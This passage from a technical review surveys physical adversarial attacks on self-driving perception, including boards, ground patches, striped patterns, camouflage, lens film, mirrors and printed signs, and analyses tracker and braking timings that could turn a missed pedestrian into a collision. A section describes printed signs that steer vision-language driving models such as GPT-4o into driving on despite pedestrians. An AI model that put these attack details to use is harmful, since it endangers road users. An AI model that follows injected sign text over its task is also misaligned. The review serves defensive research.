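| Detector | Share of frames with the vehicle detected, without boards | Share with two boards |
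|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 97% | 4% |
| Camera | 99% | 7% |
| Radar | 100% | 0% |
| Any of the three | Nearly 100% | 10% |

The two boards had a combined area of only about a quarter of a square metre. Beyond 15 metres, no detector found the vehicle in any frame. Between 10 and 5 metres, at least one detector found it in 24% of frames. The result hardly changed at speeds from 8 to 32 km/h. The attack still succeeded in about 90% of frames when the boards were up to 15 centimetres and 12 degrees out of place. Results were similar when the researchers disguised the boards as an advertisement and a roof sign on the target vehicle.

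This is much stronger physical evidence than exists for ground patches, because all the sensors recorded the same real objects from a moving car. It also shows that separate detectors don't protect a car if an attacker can mislead each of them. A ground patch can't mislead a separate lidar detector, which would still report the pedestrian. But the boards are harder to use, because someone has to hold them at computed positions around the target.

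Zhu and colleagues also tested BEVFusion on 100 edited scenes from KITTI, a public driving dataset. The share of target vehicles it found fell from 100% to 8%. They estimated each sensor's influence by changing the boards' positions, colours and angles separately. For BEVFusion, they attributed 81% of the effect to lidar and 19% to the camera. For WBFusion, which merges finished detections, the shares were 37% for lidar, 35% for the camera and 28% for radar. The estimate is rough, because moving a board can also change the camera image and the radar echo.

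Still, it is consistent with the cone test in *AdvMTO*, where lidar also had more influence than the camera on BEVFusion. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless hid pedestrians from BEVFusion by attacking only the camera. Their sheet covered 5 square metres and could have any colours, whereas *AdvMTO* limited how far the cone's colours could change. An attack on the less influential sensor can apparently still succeed if it changes enough of that sensor's data.

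### How the attacks compare

Most of these experiments were attempts to hide vehicles or a cone, so their results may not apply to pedestrians. A person returns fewer laser points and fills fewer pixels than a car, which could make them easier to hide. But a person has less surface for a pattern, and a board half a metre wide could simply block much of the person from view. Of the attacks that also change lidar data, only the one by Yang and colleagues was tried on pedestrians, and only in a simulator.

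In the main experiments below, the attacker had full knowledge of the attacked models. The results use different measures, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Study | Object | Sensors misled | Attacked models | Pedestrians tested | Kind of test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Patch on the target | Camera | Six camera-lidar models | Two people, in one scene | Edited recordings | Vehicle's mean score fell from 0.728 to 0.156 |
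| *SABER* | Cylinders near vehicles | Camera | Four camera-only models | No | Edited recordings; printed cylinder without success rates | 25% to 45% fewer vehicles detected |
| *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* | Poster on the road | Camera | Three camera-only models, each with two backbones | No | Edited recordings; physical tests | False vehicle in 37% to 63% of digital attempts |
| MSF-ADV, as adapted in *AdvMTO* | Reshaped cone | Camera and lidar | BEVFusion and DeepInteraction | No | Edited recordings | Cone hidden in 3% and 73% of cases |
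| Rooftop object, as tested by Zhu and colleagues | Shaped object on a vehicle | Camera and lidar | Separate camera, lidar and radar detectors | No | Edited recordings | Camera found 1% of vehicles, lidar 51%, radar 100% |
| Yang and colleagues | Patch and shaped object on the target | Camera and lidar | DAL | Yes | Simulator | Pedestrian AP of 0.00; no figure without attack |
| *AdvMTO* | Recoloured and reshaped cone | Camera and lidar | BEVFusion and DeepInteraction | No | Edited recordings | Cone hidden in 81% and 100% of cases |
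| Zhu and colleagues | Two boards near a vehicle | Camera, lidar and radar | Separate detectors for each sensor | No | Real boards and moving car | Vehicle missed in 90% of frames |

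## Patterns that make a vehicle misjudge distance

A detector can detect a pedestrian but misjudge the distance. The car may then brake too late if the reported distance is too long, or brake hard for no reason and endanger the traffic behind it if the distance is too short. How a pattern can cause such an error depends on how the sensor determines distance.

### How each sensor obtains distance

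A lidar measures how long its own light takes to return:

Z = c·t/2,

where Z is the distance, c is the speed of light and t is the time between sending a pulse and receiving its reflection. For a person 20 metres away, t is 133 nanoseconds. A printed pattern can change how much light comes back but hardly affects how long it takes. To falsify the distance, an attacker has to interfere with the timing or the path of the light. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes attackers who replay a lidar's pulses so that real objects seem closer or farther away. A false reflection that arrives 67 nanoseconds after the real one would add 10 metres.

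A stereo camera consists of two cameras side by side. A nearby object appears at noticeably different positions in the two images, while a distant one hardly shifts. The distance is

Z = f·b/D,

where f is the focal length in pixels, b is the baseline (the distance between the cameras) and D is the shift in pixels.

A single camera must estimate distance without the travel time that lidar measures or the second view that a stereo camera provides. At a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1.7-metre adult 20 metres away and a 1.2-metre child about 14 metres away both appear 85 pixels high. A neural network therefore has to combine several cues, such as an object's apparent size and the point where it meets the road. It learns from examples which image features go with which distances. A computed pattern can change those features and therefore the estimated distance, just as it can change a detection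 score.

### Repeating patterns and stereo cameras

Stereo software finds the shift by taking a small piece of one image and searching for the same piece along the corresponding row of the other. On a surface with regular stripes, several pieces look alike, so the software may match the wrong one.

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a baseline of 0.3 metres, the correct shift for a vehicle 20 metres ahead is 15 pixels. If the back of the vehicle has vertical stripes that repeat every 30 centimetres, the stripes are also 15 pixels apart in the image.

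| Match chosen by the software | Shift (pixels) | Calculated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Correct stripe | 15 | 20 m |
| Next stripe, in the direction of a larger shift | 30 | 10 m |
| Second stripe in the same direction | 45 | 6.7 m |
| Next stripe in the opposite direction | 0 | Infinitely far |

For a flat pattern that faces the cameras and repeats every P metres, a match that is wrong by n stripes gives

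Z′ = Z·b/(b + n·P).

The ratio of false to true distance depends only on the baseline and the spacing of the stripes, so if the software keeps making the same mistake as the car approaches, the striped vehicle always seems half as far away as it is. The attacker can also choose the direction of the error. With stripes repeating every 10 centimetres and n = −1, a vehicle 20 metres away seems to be 30 metres away. Overestimating the distance is the more dangerous mistake for a car that needs to brake.

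The formula gives the possible errors but not how often they occur. The correct stripe still matches just as well as the wrong ones, and the edges of the pattern or the surrounding bodywork can help the software identify the correct one. Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, report that repeating a computed texture had misled stereo systems on image files but performed poorly in their own research, so they also optimised the intervals within the pattern. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, modelled how a textured object would appear to both cameras at different positions and headings. They also computed textures that blend the object into its surroundings, and report that stereo models then produced false distances.

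The University of Florida (2026) announced in September, in *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, that simple repeating patterns can make a vehicle misjudge distance. Sara Rampazzi's group and two Japanese universities found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and neural networks. In a driving scenario, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The autonomous car's perception system judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger a reaction such as braking. Rampazzi says regularly spaced objects such as fences can cause similar errors without an attacker.

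The announcement gives no distances or success rates, and the researchers are due to present the study at the security conference ACM CCS in November 2026. Their result is therefore hard to compare with the poor performance of simple repetition in *DepthVanish*. A projected pattern also differs from a printed one because its brightness depends on the projector and the daylight. But the finding that very different systems share the weakness is plausible, because they all have to match one image with the other. Patches computed pixel by pixel seem to depend more on the particular network. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) tested such patches against four stages of stereo matching, from extracting features to calculating the final shifts, and found that they transferred poorly between designs.

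### Patches against single-camera depth estimation

Research on single cameras began with flat patches. Cheng and others presented one at the computer-vision conference ECCV in 2022, before the study of ground patches. In *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the flat patches tried up to then falsified the distance only in a small part of the image and failed when the camera saw them from a different angle.

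Zheng and colleagues instead computed a texture for the surface of a three-dimensional vehicle. They optimised it to work on different types of vehicle and to hold up better in rain and fog. A texture that covers the vehicle can change the apparent distance of the whole vehicle, whereas a small patch may make only one panel seem farther away. A car's software might ignore that panel if the rest of the vehicle still appeared at the right distance.

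These attacks target networks that estimate a distance for every pixel. Many camera-only detectors instead predict 3D boxes directly from images, and a pattern can move those boxes too.

### Camouflage that makes a vehicle seem to change lanes

A tracker estimates motion from successive positions, so a small error that grows steadily can do more harm than a larger constant one. If every box were half a metre too far left, the tracked vehicle would still seem to be driving straight ahead, but if the error grew from frame to frame, the vehicle would seem to be moving left.

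Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, produced a growing error with a pattern that does not change. They covered a vehicle's body with computed camouflage, leaving out the windows, mirrors and tyres. As another car approaches or passes, its cameras see the camouflage from a changing angle, and the researchers chose colours that would push the detected box farther with each new view. They maximised

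Σ d_k − λ·Σ (d_(k+1) − d_k − s)²,

where d_k is how far the box has moved in the chosen direction by frame k, s is the desired increase from one frame to the next, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term rewards a large displacement and the second a steady one. Further terms kept the box's size, orientation and detection score close to their original values, so that the vehicle stayed in the detector's output.

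The researchers rendered the camouflage onto vehicles in nuScenes recordings and attacked three camera-only detectors, BEVDet, BEVDepth and FastBEV++. In their main test, on scenarios not used to compute the camouflage, the box moved by an average of 0.12, 0.29 and 0.52 metres in three successive frames. If the frames were half a second apart, for example, the vehicle would seem to be drifting sideways into the approaching car's path at about 0.4 metres per second.

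The researchers passed the false boxes to two combinations of tracking, prediction and planning software. The planner braked at 3 m/s² or more in 55% of cases with one combination and 62% with the other. The abstract's figure of "up to 87.5%" comes from a category with only eight scenarios, and the researchers used the same eight to compute the camouflage and to test it.

One control test suggests that the drift was not the only cause of braking. Without the term that rewards displacement, the attack moved BEVDet's box only 0.12 metres by the third frame, but the planner still braked hard in 16% and 23% of cases, compared with 58% and 65% for the full attack. A comparison with ordinary paint would show how often other changes to the image, or the traffic situation itself, made the planner brake.

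The attacker also needs to know a lot about the target. Camouflage computed for one detector moved another detector's bounding box by at most 0.13 metres in the final frame. Ju and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the victim's planning software, but they chose the direction and size of the drift by searching for the values that most disturbed a planner.

Their two scenarios, sudden braking and abandoned overtaking, both make the car more cautious than it should be. Camouflage that made a vehicle seem to move out of the way could lead to a collision instead. Patterned clothing might similarly make a pedestrian seem to be walking away from the road, but clothing changes shape with every step.

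### Bending the light before it reaches the sensor

An attacker who can touch the car can alter what the sensor receives without putting anything on the road. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich did this with a film that bends light by a fixed angle. Their abstract in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026) calls this a perspective-shift attack. Laskov (2026) notes in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the attacker has to stick the film over the camera or lidar.

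The film barely changes the travel time of the lidar's light, so the measured range stays about right, but the direction is wrong. If a pedestrian stands 10 metres straight ahead and the film turns the light by 20 degrees, the person appears 9.4 metres ahead and 3.4 metres to the side (10·cos 20° and 10·sin 20°), which could be in the next lane or on the pavement. The detector's confidence score may be as high as before, because the person's shape has hardly changed.

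The researchers tested the film in a simulation, in the laboratory and on a real autonomous research vehicle. A shift of 20 degrees significantly impaired camera-based lane detection and lidar odometry, which calculates the car's own movement from successive scans. The researchers conclude that the car could enter the opposite lane. As the geometry would suggest, object detectors lost little confidence although the objects' positions had changed. These tests provide stronger physical evidence than a rendered pattern does, but they concern an attacker who has tampered with the car. The abstract reports effects on tasks that use one sensor, not on a detector that fuses both.

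*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies a related attack that falsifies distance estimates by damaging the camera's optics; a scratch is enough. Unlike a ground patch, a scratch or film travels with the car and can affect every junction on its route.

Mirrors outside the car can falsify lidar measurements. A lidar calculates the position of each point as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line. If a pulse hits a mirror 5 metres away and continues for another 5 metres to a wall, the lidar records a point 10 metres away in the direction of the mirror, where there may be nothing. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used this to create false obstacles and to hide real ones by deflecting the pulses away from them. In a later version at VehicleSec, they traced the errors through a complete vehicle running Autoware, up to emergency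 braking. A mirror of 0.18 square metres, costing less than 60 dollars, was enough to create high-confidence false detections.

### When lidar corrects a false camera distance

Whether a false camera distance matters in a fusion model depends first on whether the model uses the camera to estimate distance at all.

| Fusion design | What determines the position of the image data | Where a false camera distance can enter |
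|---|---|---|
| *CLOCs*: merges finished 2D and 3D boxes | The lidar detector's 3D box | Nowhere, because the camera supplies only 2D boxes |
| PointAugmenting: attaches image features to lidar points | The measured position of each point | Nowhere directly |
| BEVFusion: spreads image features across a grid | Distances estimated from the image | In the choice of grid cells |

In the first two designs, a pattern could still lower a pedestrian's score, but the position comes from the lidar as long as the person returns enough points. In BEVFusion, the camera and lidar can give different positions for the same person.

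Suppose a pedestrian stands 10 metres ahead and the grid cells are 0.4 metres wide. If a pattern makes the network estimate 10.4 metres, the camera features land one cell behind the lidar features. The convolution layers can probably correct this. If the network estimates 14 metres, the camera features land ten cells behind, too far for a few such layers to combine them with the lidar features.

The model then has lidar features without matching camera features at 10 metres, and camera features without matching lidar features at 14 metres. It might still report the person in the right place, drop the person because the score at 10 metres is too low, or report a second, false person at 14 metres. The outcome depends on the learned weights, and a distant pedestrian is at greater risk because fewer laser points support the correct position.

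By this reasoning, lidar could probably correct a drift as small as the one Ju and colleagues produced, which averaged little more than one cell even in the third frame. They name sensor fusion as a possible defence but tested only cameras. The Florida announcement doesn't mention lidar, and its results don't apply directly to BEVFusion, which estimates distance separately for each image, without stereo matching.

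Researchers studying fused systems have mostly attacked the lidar. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) found that fusion can filter out crude false laser points because they don't match the camera image. A camera's box around an object gives the object's direction but not its distance, so the object could be anywhere in a pyramid-shaped region called a frustum. The paper's frustum attack avoids the filtering by placing false laser points inside that region, where they match the box. According to Duke University (2022), in *WARNING*, the attack can make objects seem closer or farther away without being noticed. Gupta and Passerone report that the researchers evaluated it on five fusion models, covering three ways of combining the sensors.

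The frustum attack shows that a camera may fail to correct a false lidar distance. With a printed pattern, the camera distance is false and the lidar distance is correct. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) studied a closer case and found that attacks on the camera alone had limited effect in vehicles with several sensors, although it used tampered sensor data, not printed patterns. This supports the view that lidar usually overrides the camera, but some networks may be exceptions, since Cheng and colleagues hid pedestrians from BEVFusion by attacking only the camera.

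Cheng and colleagues measured the loss of detections, but not where BEVFusion placed the hidden pedestrians' camera features on its grid. Researchers could test whether misplaced features caused the misses by repeating the attack with the patch still in place, but replacing BEVFusion's image-based distance estimates with the correct distances from the lidar. If the pedestrians reappeared, the patch had hidden them mainly by sending their features to the wrong cells. If they stayed hidden, the patch had mainly damaged the features themselves, and better distance estimates would not protect the model.

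A second test could use a pattern computed to change BEVFusion's estimate of a pedestrian's distance without lowering the detection score. The researchers would need to report the error in metres for each frame, because AP doesn't show how far each box is from the person.

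## When a missed detection becomes a collision

If a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame, the car will usually still avoid them. For a collision to happen, the error has to last until the tracker drops the person, and the planner has to choose a path through where the person is standing. Every other system that could stop the car also has to fail or react too late.

### How many missed frames end a track

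Many trackers start a track after a set number of consecutive detections and delete it after a set number of consecutive misses. During a short gap in detections, the tracker predicts the person's position from earlier movement, so the planner still avoids that spot. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists the settings of two open driving systems and a research tracker. The last three columns below assume a detector that processes ten frames a second.

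| Tracker | Detections to start a track | Misses to delete it | Time until deletion | Distance driven at 30 km/h | Distance driven at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 4 | 6 | 0.6 s | 5 m | 8 m |
| Autoware.AI | 3 | 5 | 0.5 s | 4 m | 7 m |
| Research tracker | 4 | 40 | 4 s | 33 m | 56 m |

A single detection restarts the count of misses. If a patch hid a person in 90% of frames, and each frame were independent, the chance of missing the person in a given run of six frames would be 53%, and in a given run of forty it would be 1.5%. But a stationary camera records almost the same view of a sheet in every frame, so the misses probably come in long runs.

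A long memory helps only if the tracker already has a track for the person. Apollo's tracker starts a track only after four detections in a row, so a patch that disturbs the detector from the moment someone comes into view only has to prevent such a run. Because of the same rule, once the patch stops working, the tracker needs another four frames, or 0.4 seconds, before it reports the person to the planner.

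### Braking distance and the reach of the patch

Once the tracker has dropped the person, the planner may keep the car's speed or accelerate. Whether a later detection can still prevent a collision depends on the stopping distance:

d = v·t + v²/(2a),

where v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes take effect and a is the deceleration. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, a car travelling at 30 km/h needs 4.2 metres for the delay and 5.0 for braking, or about 9 metres in total. At 50 km/h it needs 6.9 and 13.8 metres, or about 21.

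The ground patch worked on BEVFusion-PKU only up to about 9 metres from the car. If a person stands beside the patch and the car approaches at 50 km/h, the car has to react 21 metres away, where the patch has no measured effect, so it should be braking before the patch starts to work. At 30 km/h, the distance at which the car has to react is almost equal to the patch's range, so the patch could matter if the car brakes at the last moment.

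Even then, a patch could interrupt braking that has already begun. Suppose the car travelling at 50 km/h starts to react at the last possible moment, 21 metres from the person. At 9 metres it is still moving at 40 km/h. If the patch hides the person from that point on, a tracker with Apollo's settings deletes the track 0.6 seconds later, when the car is 3.5 metres away and moving at 25 km/h. If the planner then releases the brakes, the car hits the person at about 25 km/h. If the planner always completes an emergency stop once it has begun, the car stops in time. The forty-frame tracker would keep the track until after the car had stopped.

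These examples put the person beside the sheet, but the 9-metre limit is the distance from the car to the sheet, which can be quite different from the distance to the person. To hide someone from a car 21 metres away, a patch with a reach of 9 metres would have to lie at least 12 metres closer to the car than the person is. Cheng and colleagues report that the attack worked better on objects near the patch and the car, so a person that far beyond the sheet is probably harder to hide. They don't report results by the person's distance.

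A moving car also passes the sheet quickly. The example camera from the earlier calculations is 1.5 metres high and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If its image extends 450 pixels below the horizon, it shows the road only from 3.3 metres onwards. As the car approaches a 2.5-metre sheet whose centre is 9 metres away, the camera sees the whole sheet until the centre is about 4.6 metres away. At 30 km/h this takes half a second, or about five frames, one fewer than Apollo's tracker needs to delete a track. Cheng and colleagues tested no distance below 7 metres, so we don't know whether the patch works over the last part of this stretch.

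### A car starting from rest

The patch has much more time to work when a car is waiting beside a crossing. If the car waits for 20 seconds with the sheet 7 metres ahead, the detector processes 200 frames from nearly the same viewpoint, which could be enough to outlast even the forty-frame tracker. The main ground-patch test also used a scene recorded from a stationary car, so the evidence fits this case best.

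Cheng and colleagues point out that a car stopped behind another vehicle at a junction or in a car park could hit that vehicle if it fails to detect it when setting off. A car could also hit an undetected pedestrian when the traffic light changes.

Suppose a person is standing in the lane 8 metres ahead of a stopped car, and the car accelerates at 2 m/s². It would reach the person after 2.8 seconds, at 20 km/h. Someone walking across at 1.4 metres per second would cover 4 metres in that time, so many people would already have left the lane. Someone who stops, walks slowly or steps out later might still be there.

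The view of the sheet changes as the car moves forward, so the detector may report the person again. If that happens after 3 metres and the brakes take effect half a second later, the car stops 1.6 metres short of the person. If the tracker first needs another 0.4 seconds to start a new track, the car hits the person at about 13 km/h. The outcome therefore depends on these short delays and on how long the patch keeps working once the car moves, which Cheng and colleagues did not measure.

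### What else might stop the car

A lidar obstacle check can stop the car whenever enough laser points rise above the road in the planned path, even if it can't tell that they come from a pedestrian. A flat ground patch doesn't remove those points, so the check is probably the most useful separate channel against one. It has to use the laser points directly, because the patch has already disturbed the fused features. It also has to ignore spray, leaves and other harmless returns, and a rule that filters these out may also filter out some people at long range.

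Printed colours don't affect radar either, but a person returns a much weaker echo than a car. Radar also measures speed mainly along its line of sight, so it can have trouble distinguishing a pedestrian from the background when they are standing still or walking across that line.

Automatic emergency braking helps only if it can detect the person without the network the patch has fooled. If it uses the same list of objects as that network, it misses the person too. In the Toyota test by Sato and colleagues, the factory-fitted emergency brake didn't engage in any of the ten crashes into cardboard boxes. Boxes are a poor substitute for pedestrians, but the test shows that having such a system doesn't guarantee a stop.

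A safety driver could see a pedestrian in front of a waiting car and brake, although the 2.8 seconds in the example leave little time for someone who is not watching the road. A remote operator is less likely to help because, unless they are already watching, the car has to send a request for assistance, and losing track of the pedestrian doesn't trigger one if the software hasn't detected the error.

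### Studies that let the software drive

Wang and colleagues tested whether attacks that fool a detector also make a car break traffic rules. They printed full-size stop signs with patterns from three earlier attacks, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured how often four camera-only detectors recognised them at each distance. They then simulated a car driving at 25 to 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h) and randomly removed its stop-sign detections to match the measured rates. A tracker, Apollo's planner and the control software handled the rest of the driving.

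None of the five combinations of attack and detector made the car run a stop sign in ten runs at each speed. Yet the attack on one detector, YOLOv2, had an average success rate of 71% across nine distance ranges. In the five ranges beyond 20 metres, YOLOv2 missed the ordinary sign as well. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. The attack reduced detections only at less than 10 metres, by which time the car should already have been braking.

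The researchers then computed new patterns for the distances between the point where the detector first recognises the sign and the last point where the car can still stop. They also matched the mix of sign sizes used in the optimisation to what an approaching camera records, with many frames of a small, distant sign and few of a large one. With these patterns, the car failed to stop in about 70% of runs, averaged over the settings in which it had always obeyed an ordinary sign.

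Making the tracker keep objects for longer didn't stop the attack. At 35 mph with hard braking, the new pattern against YOLOv5 succeeded in every run, even when the tracker kept objects for forty frames without a detection. The detector had missed the sign almost every time beyond 20 metres, so the tracker rarely had a track to keep.

Wang and colleagues also tested a patterned T-shirt meant to hide its wearer. They inserted the pattern into real video and used the resulting detection rates in the simulator.

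| Speed | Detector | Collisions with original pattern | Collisions with redesigned pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | YOLOv2 | 20% | 50% |
| 25 mph | YOLOv3 | 0% | 50% |
| 25 mph | YOLOv5 | 0% | 70% |
| 30 mph | YOLOv2 | 100% | 100% |
| 30 mph | YOLOv3 | 50% | 100% |
| 30 mph | YOLOv5 | 10% | 80% |
| 35 mph | YOLOv2 | 100% | 100% |
| 35 mph | YOLOv3 | 80% | 100% |
| 35 mph | YOLOv5 | 60% | 90% |

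The averages are 47% and 82%, but the researchers give no collision rates for an ordinary T-shirt. In the stop-sign test, they left out YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph because the car also ran ordinary signs in those settings. The T-shirt table includes all three settings, and without them the averages would be 23% and 73%. This correction is rough because a detector may recognise people and signs at different distances.

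The simulation may also understate the effect of some attacks, because it removes detections at random. A real pattern can cause long runs of misses, which make a tracker drop an object, and random removal breaks up those runs. The study still gives good reason not to infer collisions from a detector's average miss rate. It doesn't measure the risk from a ground patch, since the patterns were on the target and the car had no lidar.

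*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) later tested patches on three camera-based driving programs that had full control of a car in the CARLA simulator, without changing the programs' code. Patches designed to stop the car often worked across the programs. Patches designed to steer it off course faced an extra obstacle in two of them, NEAT and TCP, which ignore the neural network's steering if it points too far from the next GPS point on the route and steer towards that point instead. This rule can correct a false turn, but it can't correct a failure to detect a pedestrian, because a GPS route contains no information about pedestrians.

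How long an error lasted also mattered in *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), which put a flower pattern on simulated pedestrians' T-shirts to make a car detect a stop sign. One pedestrian never stopped the car in ten runs, and neither did two pedestrians who stood still, each wearing half of the pattern. When the two walked alongside the car and stayed in view, it stopped in up to 50% of runs. A ground patch in front of a waiting car stays in view without anyone moving, although hiding a person is a different task from creating a false stop sign.

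The same paper describes an earlier attack on TransFuser, a driving program that combines camera and lidar data. The attack's designers wanted a pedestrian's patterned clothing to make the car speed up and hit the wearer. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues consider the set-up unrealistic because the pedestrian stood still in the middle of the road, facing the car.

Some newer systems plan directly from sensor data, without passing a list of tracked objects to a separate planner. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested a patch on four such planners, using one recorded drive. The collision rate rose from 16.7% to 33.3% for two of them and from 8.3% to 25.0% for a third, while a random texture left it unchanged for all four. These rates are all multiples of one twelfth, so each increase may represent two more collisions in twelve cases. The result suggests that planners without an object list can still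 be vulnerable to patches, but one drive is too little data to establish how common the effect is.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) shows a perception error leading to late braking, although the attack used falsified data shared between vehicles, not a patch. The false data made a stopped car seem to be outside the lane. In four of ten simulated runs, the approaching car braked late, with less than 1.5 seconds left before impact instead of 2.6. In the worst case, it was still travelling at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left.

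### What deployed vehicles use

The ground-patch results apply most directly to vehicles that merge camera and lidar features in one network. Cheng and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no openly available production-grade system yet used the advanced fusion models they attacked. Apollo and Autoware.AI instead combined the separate decisions from each sensor, which is one reason Cheng and colleagues didn't simulate an attack on a complete driving system. They also suggested that Apollo gave its lidar results more weight than its camera results, which would limit the effect of a ground patch.

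Autoware has since changed. *Discovering Sensor-Fusion-Vulnerabilities in autonomous driving systems against LiDAR attacks*, a poster by Yoshida, Sato and colleagues for the 2025 NDSS security symposium, describes the newer Autoware Universe. One part of the software groups nearby laser points into clusters, projects them into the camera image, and labels a cluster as an object only if it overlaps enough with a box from the camera detector. A separate neural network searches the lidar data for objects, and the software merges the results.

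If a patch made the camera detector miss a pedestrian, the first part would no longer label that person's laser points as an object. The second could still report the person if it ran CenterPoint, which uses only lidar, but the other available network, PointPainting, also uses camera data. So even in a system with separate detectors, a camera error can override a correct lidar measurement, depending on how the developers combine the results.

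Yoshida and colleagues simulated an attack that erased the laser points of a parked car. The approaching car hit it in all five runs, whether it used lidar alone or either network together with the camera. The camera could still detect the parked car, but the software had no laser points to match with the detection. This is the reverse of a ground-patch attack, and it shows that a second sensor doesn't help if the software requires both to agree.

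Cheng and colleagues describe Tesla's perception as entirely camera-based and say Waymo and Momenta use camera-lidar fusion. They don't specify at which stage those two companies combine the data, so their experiments don't show whether any commercial robotaxi has the weakness they found in BEVFusion.

All the collisions in these experiments happened in simulators, except for the Toyota's crashes into cardboard boxes, so they don't show whether a patch has ever caused a crash on a public road. To attribute a crash to a patch, investigators would need the stored sensor data and would have to show that the detector finds the person once they edit the pattern out of the images. A crash report that records only a missed pedestrian wouldn't be enough, because detectors also miss people without any attack.

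### A printed sign that changes the decision

A car can also endanger a pedestrian whom its software has recognised. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used printed signs to influence vision-language models, which process images and text. One target was DriveLM, a driving system that queries such a model about the scene and then about what the car should do. With people on the crossing, the model's output was initially to brake. After the researchers added an optimised sign, the output changed to turning left, although the model still identified the pedestrians.

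With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the signs produced the attacker's chosen decision in 82% of cases on images that the researchers had not used to design them, compared with 2% without a sign. The wording mattered more than the appearance. When the aim was to make the car proceed, plain signs with well-chosen words succeeded in 66% of cases, and optimising the colours as well raised this to 84%.

The researchers also printed signs and tested them with a small robotic vehicle facing another robot, with no people present. GPT-4o chose to drive on in 88% of cases when the other robot carried a sign, compared with 4% when it didn't. One answer included a warning that driving forward could cause a collision, but the model still followed the sign.

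Burbano and colleagues needed only the language model's outputs to design their signs, whereas designing the ground patch required full knowledge of the detector. Better pedestrian detection wouldn't prevent their attack, because the model had already identified the people. A lidar check that can stop the car could catch both kinds of error if neither the detector nor the language model can override it.

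## Defences and how far they have been tested

Possible defences against a ground patch include a separate lidar check and changes to the detector's design, its training or the images it receives. The fairest test of any of them is an adaptive attack, in which researchers compute a new patch for the defended system. An old patch may fail simply because the model has changed, and an attacker who knows about the defence would compute a new one. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an adaptive test of any defence against ground patches on a camera-lidar model.

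### Changing the detector's design

Cheng and colleagues recommend ResNet50, the more local of the two image backbones. Switching to it lowers BEVFusion-MIT's mAP by only 0.011, but they report no ground-patch attack on the retrained model.

A local backbone doesn't stop patches on the target, even if it stops patches on the ground. Cheng and colleagues put a one-square-metre patch on the back of a vehicle and measured the vehicle's mean detection score.

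| Model | Image backbone | Score without patch | Score with patch | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | ResNet | 0.655 | 0.070 | 89% |
| DeepInteraction | ResNet | 0.658 | 0.110 | 83% |
| UVTR | ResNet | 0.894 | 0.189 | 79% |
| PointAugmenting | Convolutional network | 0.734 | 0.177 | 76% |
| BEVFusion-PKU | Swin | 0.712 | 0.168 | 76% |
| BEVFusion-MIT | Swin | 0.714 | 0.219 | 69% |

The three ResNet models' scores fell more than those of the two Swin models, but one vehicle in one scene is too little evidence to show that ResNet is more vulnerable. Distance also gave little protection. In a simulator, a patch of the same size lowered DeepInteraction's score from 0.655 to 0.146 for a vehicle 15 metres away.

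Another defence limits how far image features can lower the score of an object that the lidar supports. In the invented network used earlier to explain fusion, the lidar features added 4.1 to the sum, while the image features added 1.4 without the patch and −0.6 with it. If the network counted a negative image contribution as zero, the sum would be 4.1 and the score 0.35, so the software would still report the pedestrian.

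The drawback is that the camera could no longer correct the lidar when the laser points come from a post or a bush. A compromise would let the image lower the sum by at most 0.2, which would still leave a score of 0.31. In a real network, the later layers mix camera and lidar features too thoroughly to separate their contributions, so developers would need a second detection head that computes a score from lidar features alone. Cheng and colleagues did not test such a limit.

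### Training with patches

In adversarial training, developers attack the model while it is learning. They look for network weights θ that achieve

min over θ of E[ max over p of loss(θ; A(x, p, τ), l) ].

The inner part finds the pattern p that causes the largest detection error, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that error. As before, A places the pattern in the image x under the conditions τ, and l is the lidar data.

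Adversarial training takes roughly eleven times as long as ordinary training if each training step includes ten steps of patch optimisation. Ten steps is still a weak attack compared with the 1,000 that Cheng and colleagues used for each ground patch. The model also learns to resist only the kinds of patch used in training, so a larger patch or one in a different position might still fool it. Cheng and others published an adversarial training method for single-camera depth estimation in 2023, but they report no ground-patch results for a fusion model trained this way.

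### Training for missing or damaged sensor data

Developers can also remove one sensor's data at random during training, so that the model learns to work without it. Zhang and colleagues used both sensors in half of the training samples, only the camera in a quarter and only the lidar in a quarter. When they trained BEVFusion-MIT this way without other changes, it performed worse, even when the cameras were missing.

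Grace-BEV produced much better results. It adds a second way of placing image features on the top-down grid and trains the parts of the network in stages. Dong and colleagues left the original detector unchanged and trained a small additional network, the Post Fusion Stabilizer, to correct the fused grid before it reaches the detection head.

| Model and change | mAP with clean data, before and after | mAP without cameras, before and after | Added parameters |
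|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT, random sensor loss only | 0.669 and 0.561 | 0.562 and 0.441 | None |
| BEVFusion-MIT, Grace-BEV | 0.669 and 0.683 | 0.562 and 0.636 | 1.2 million |
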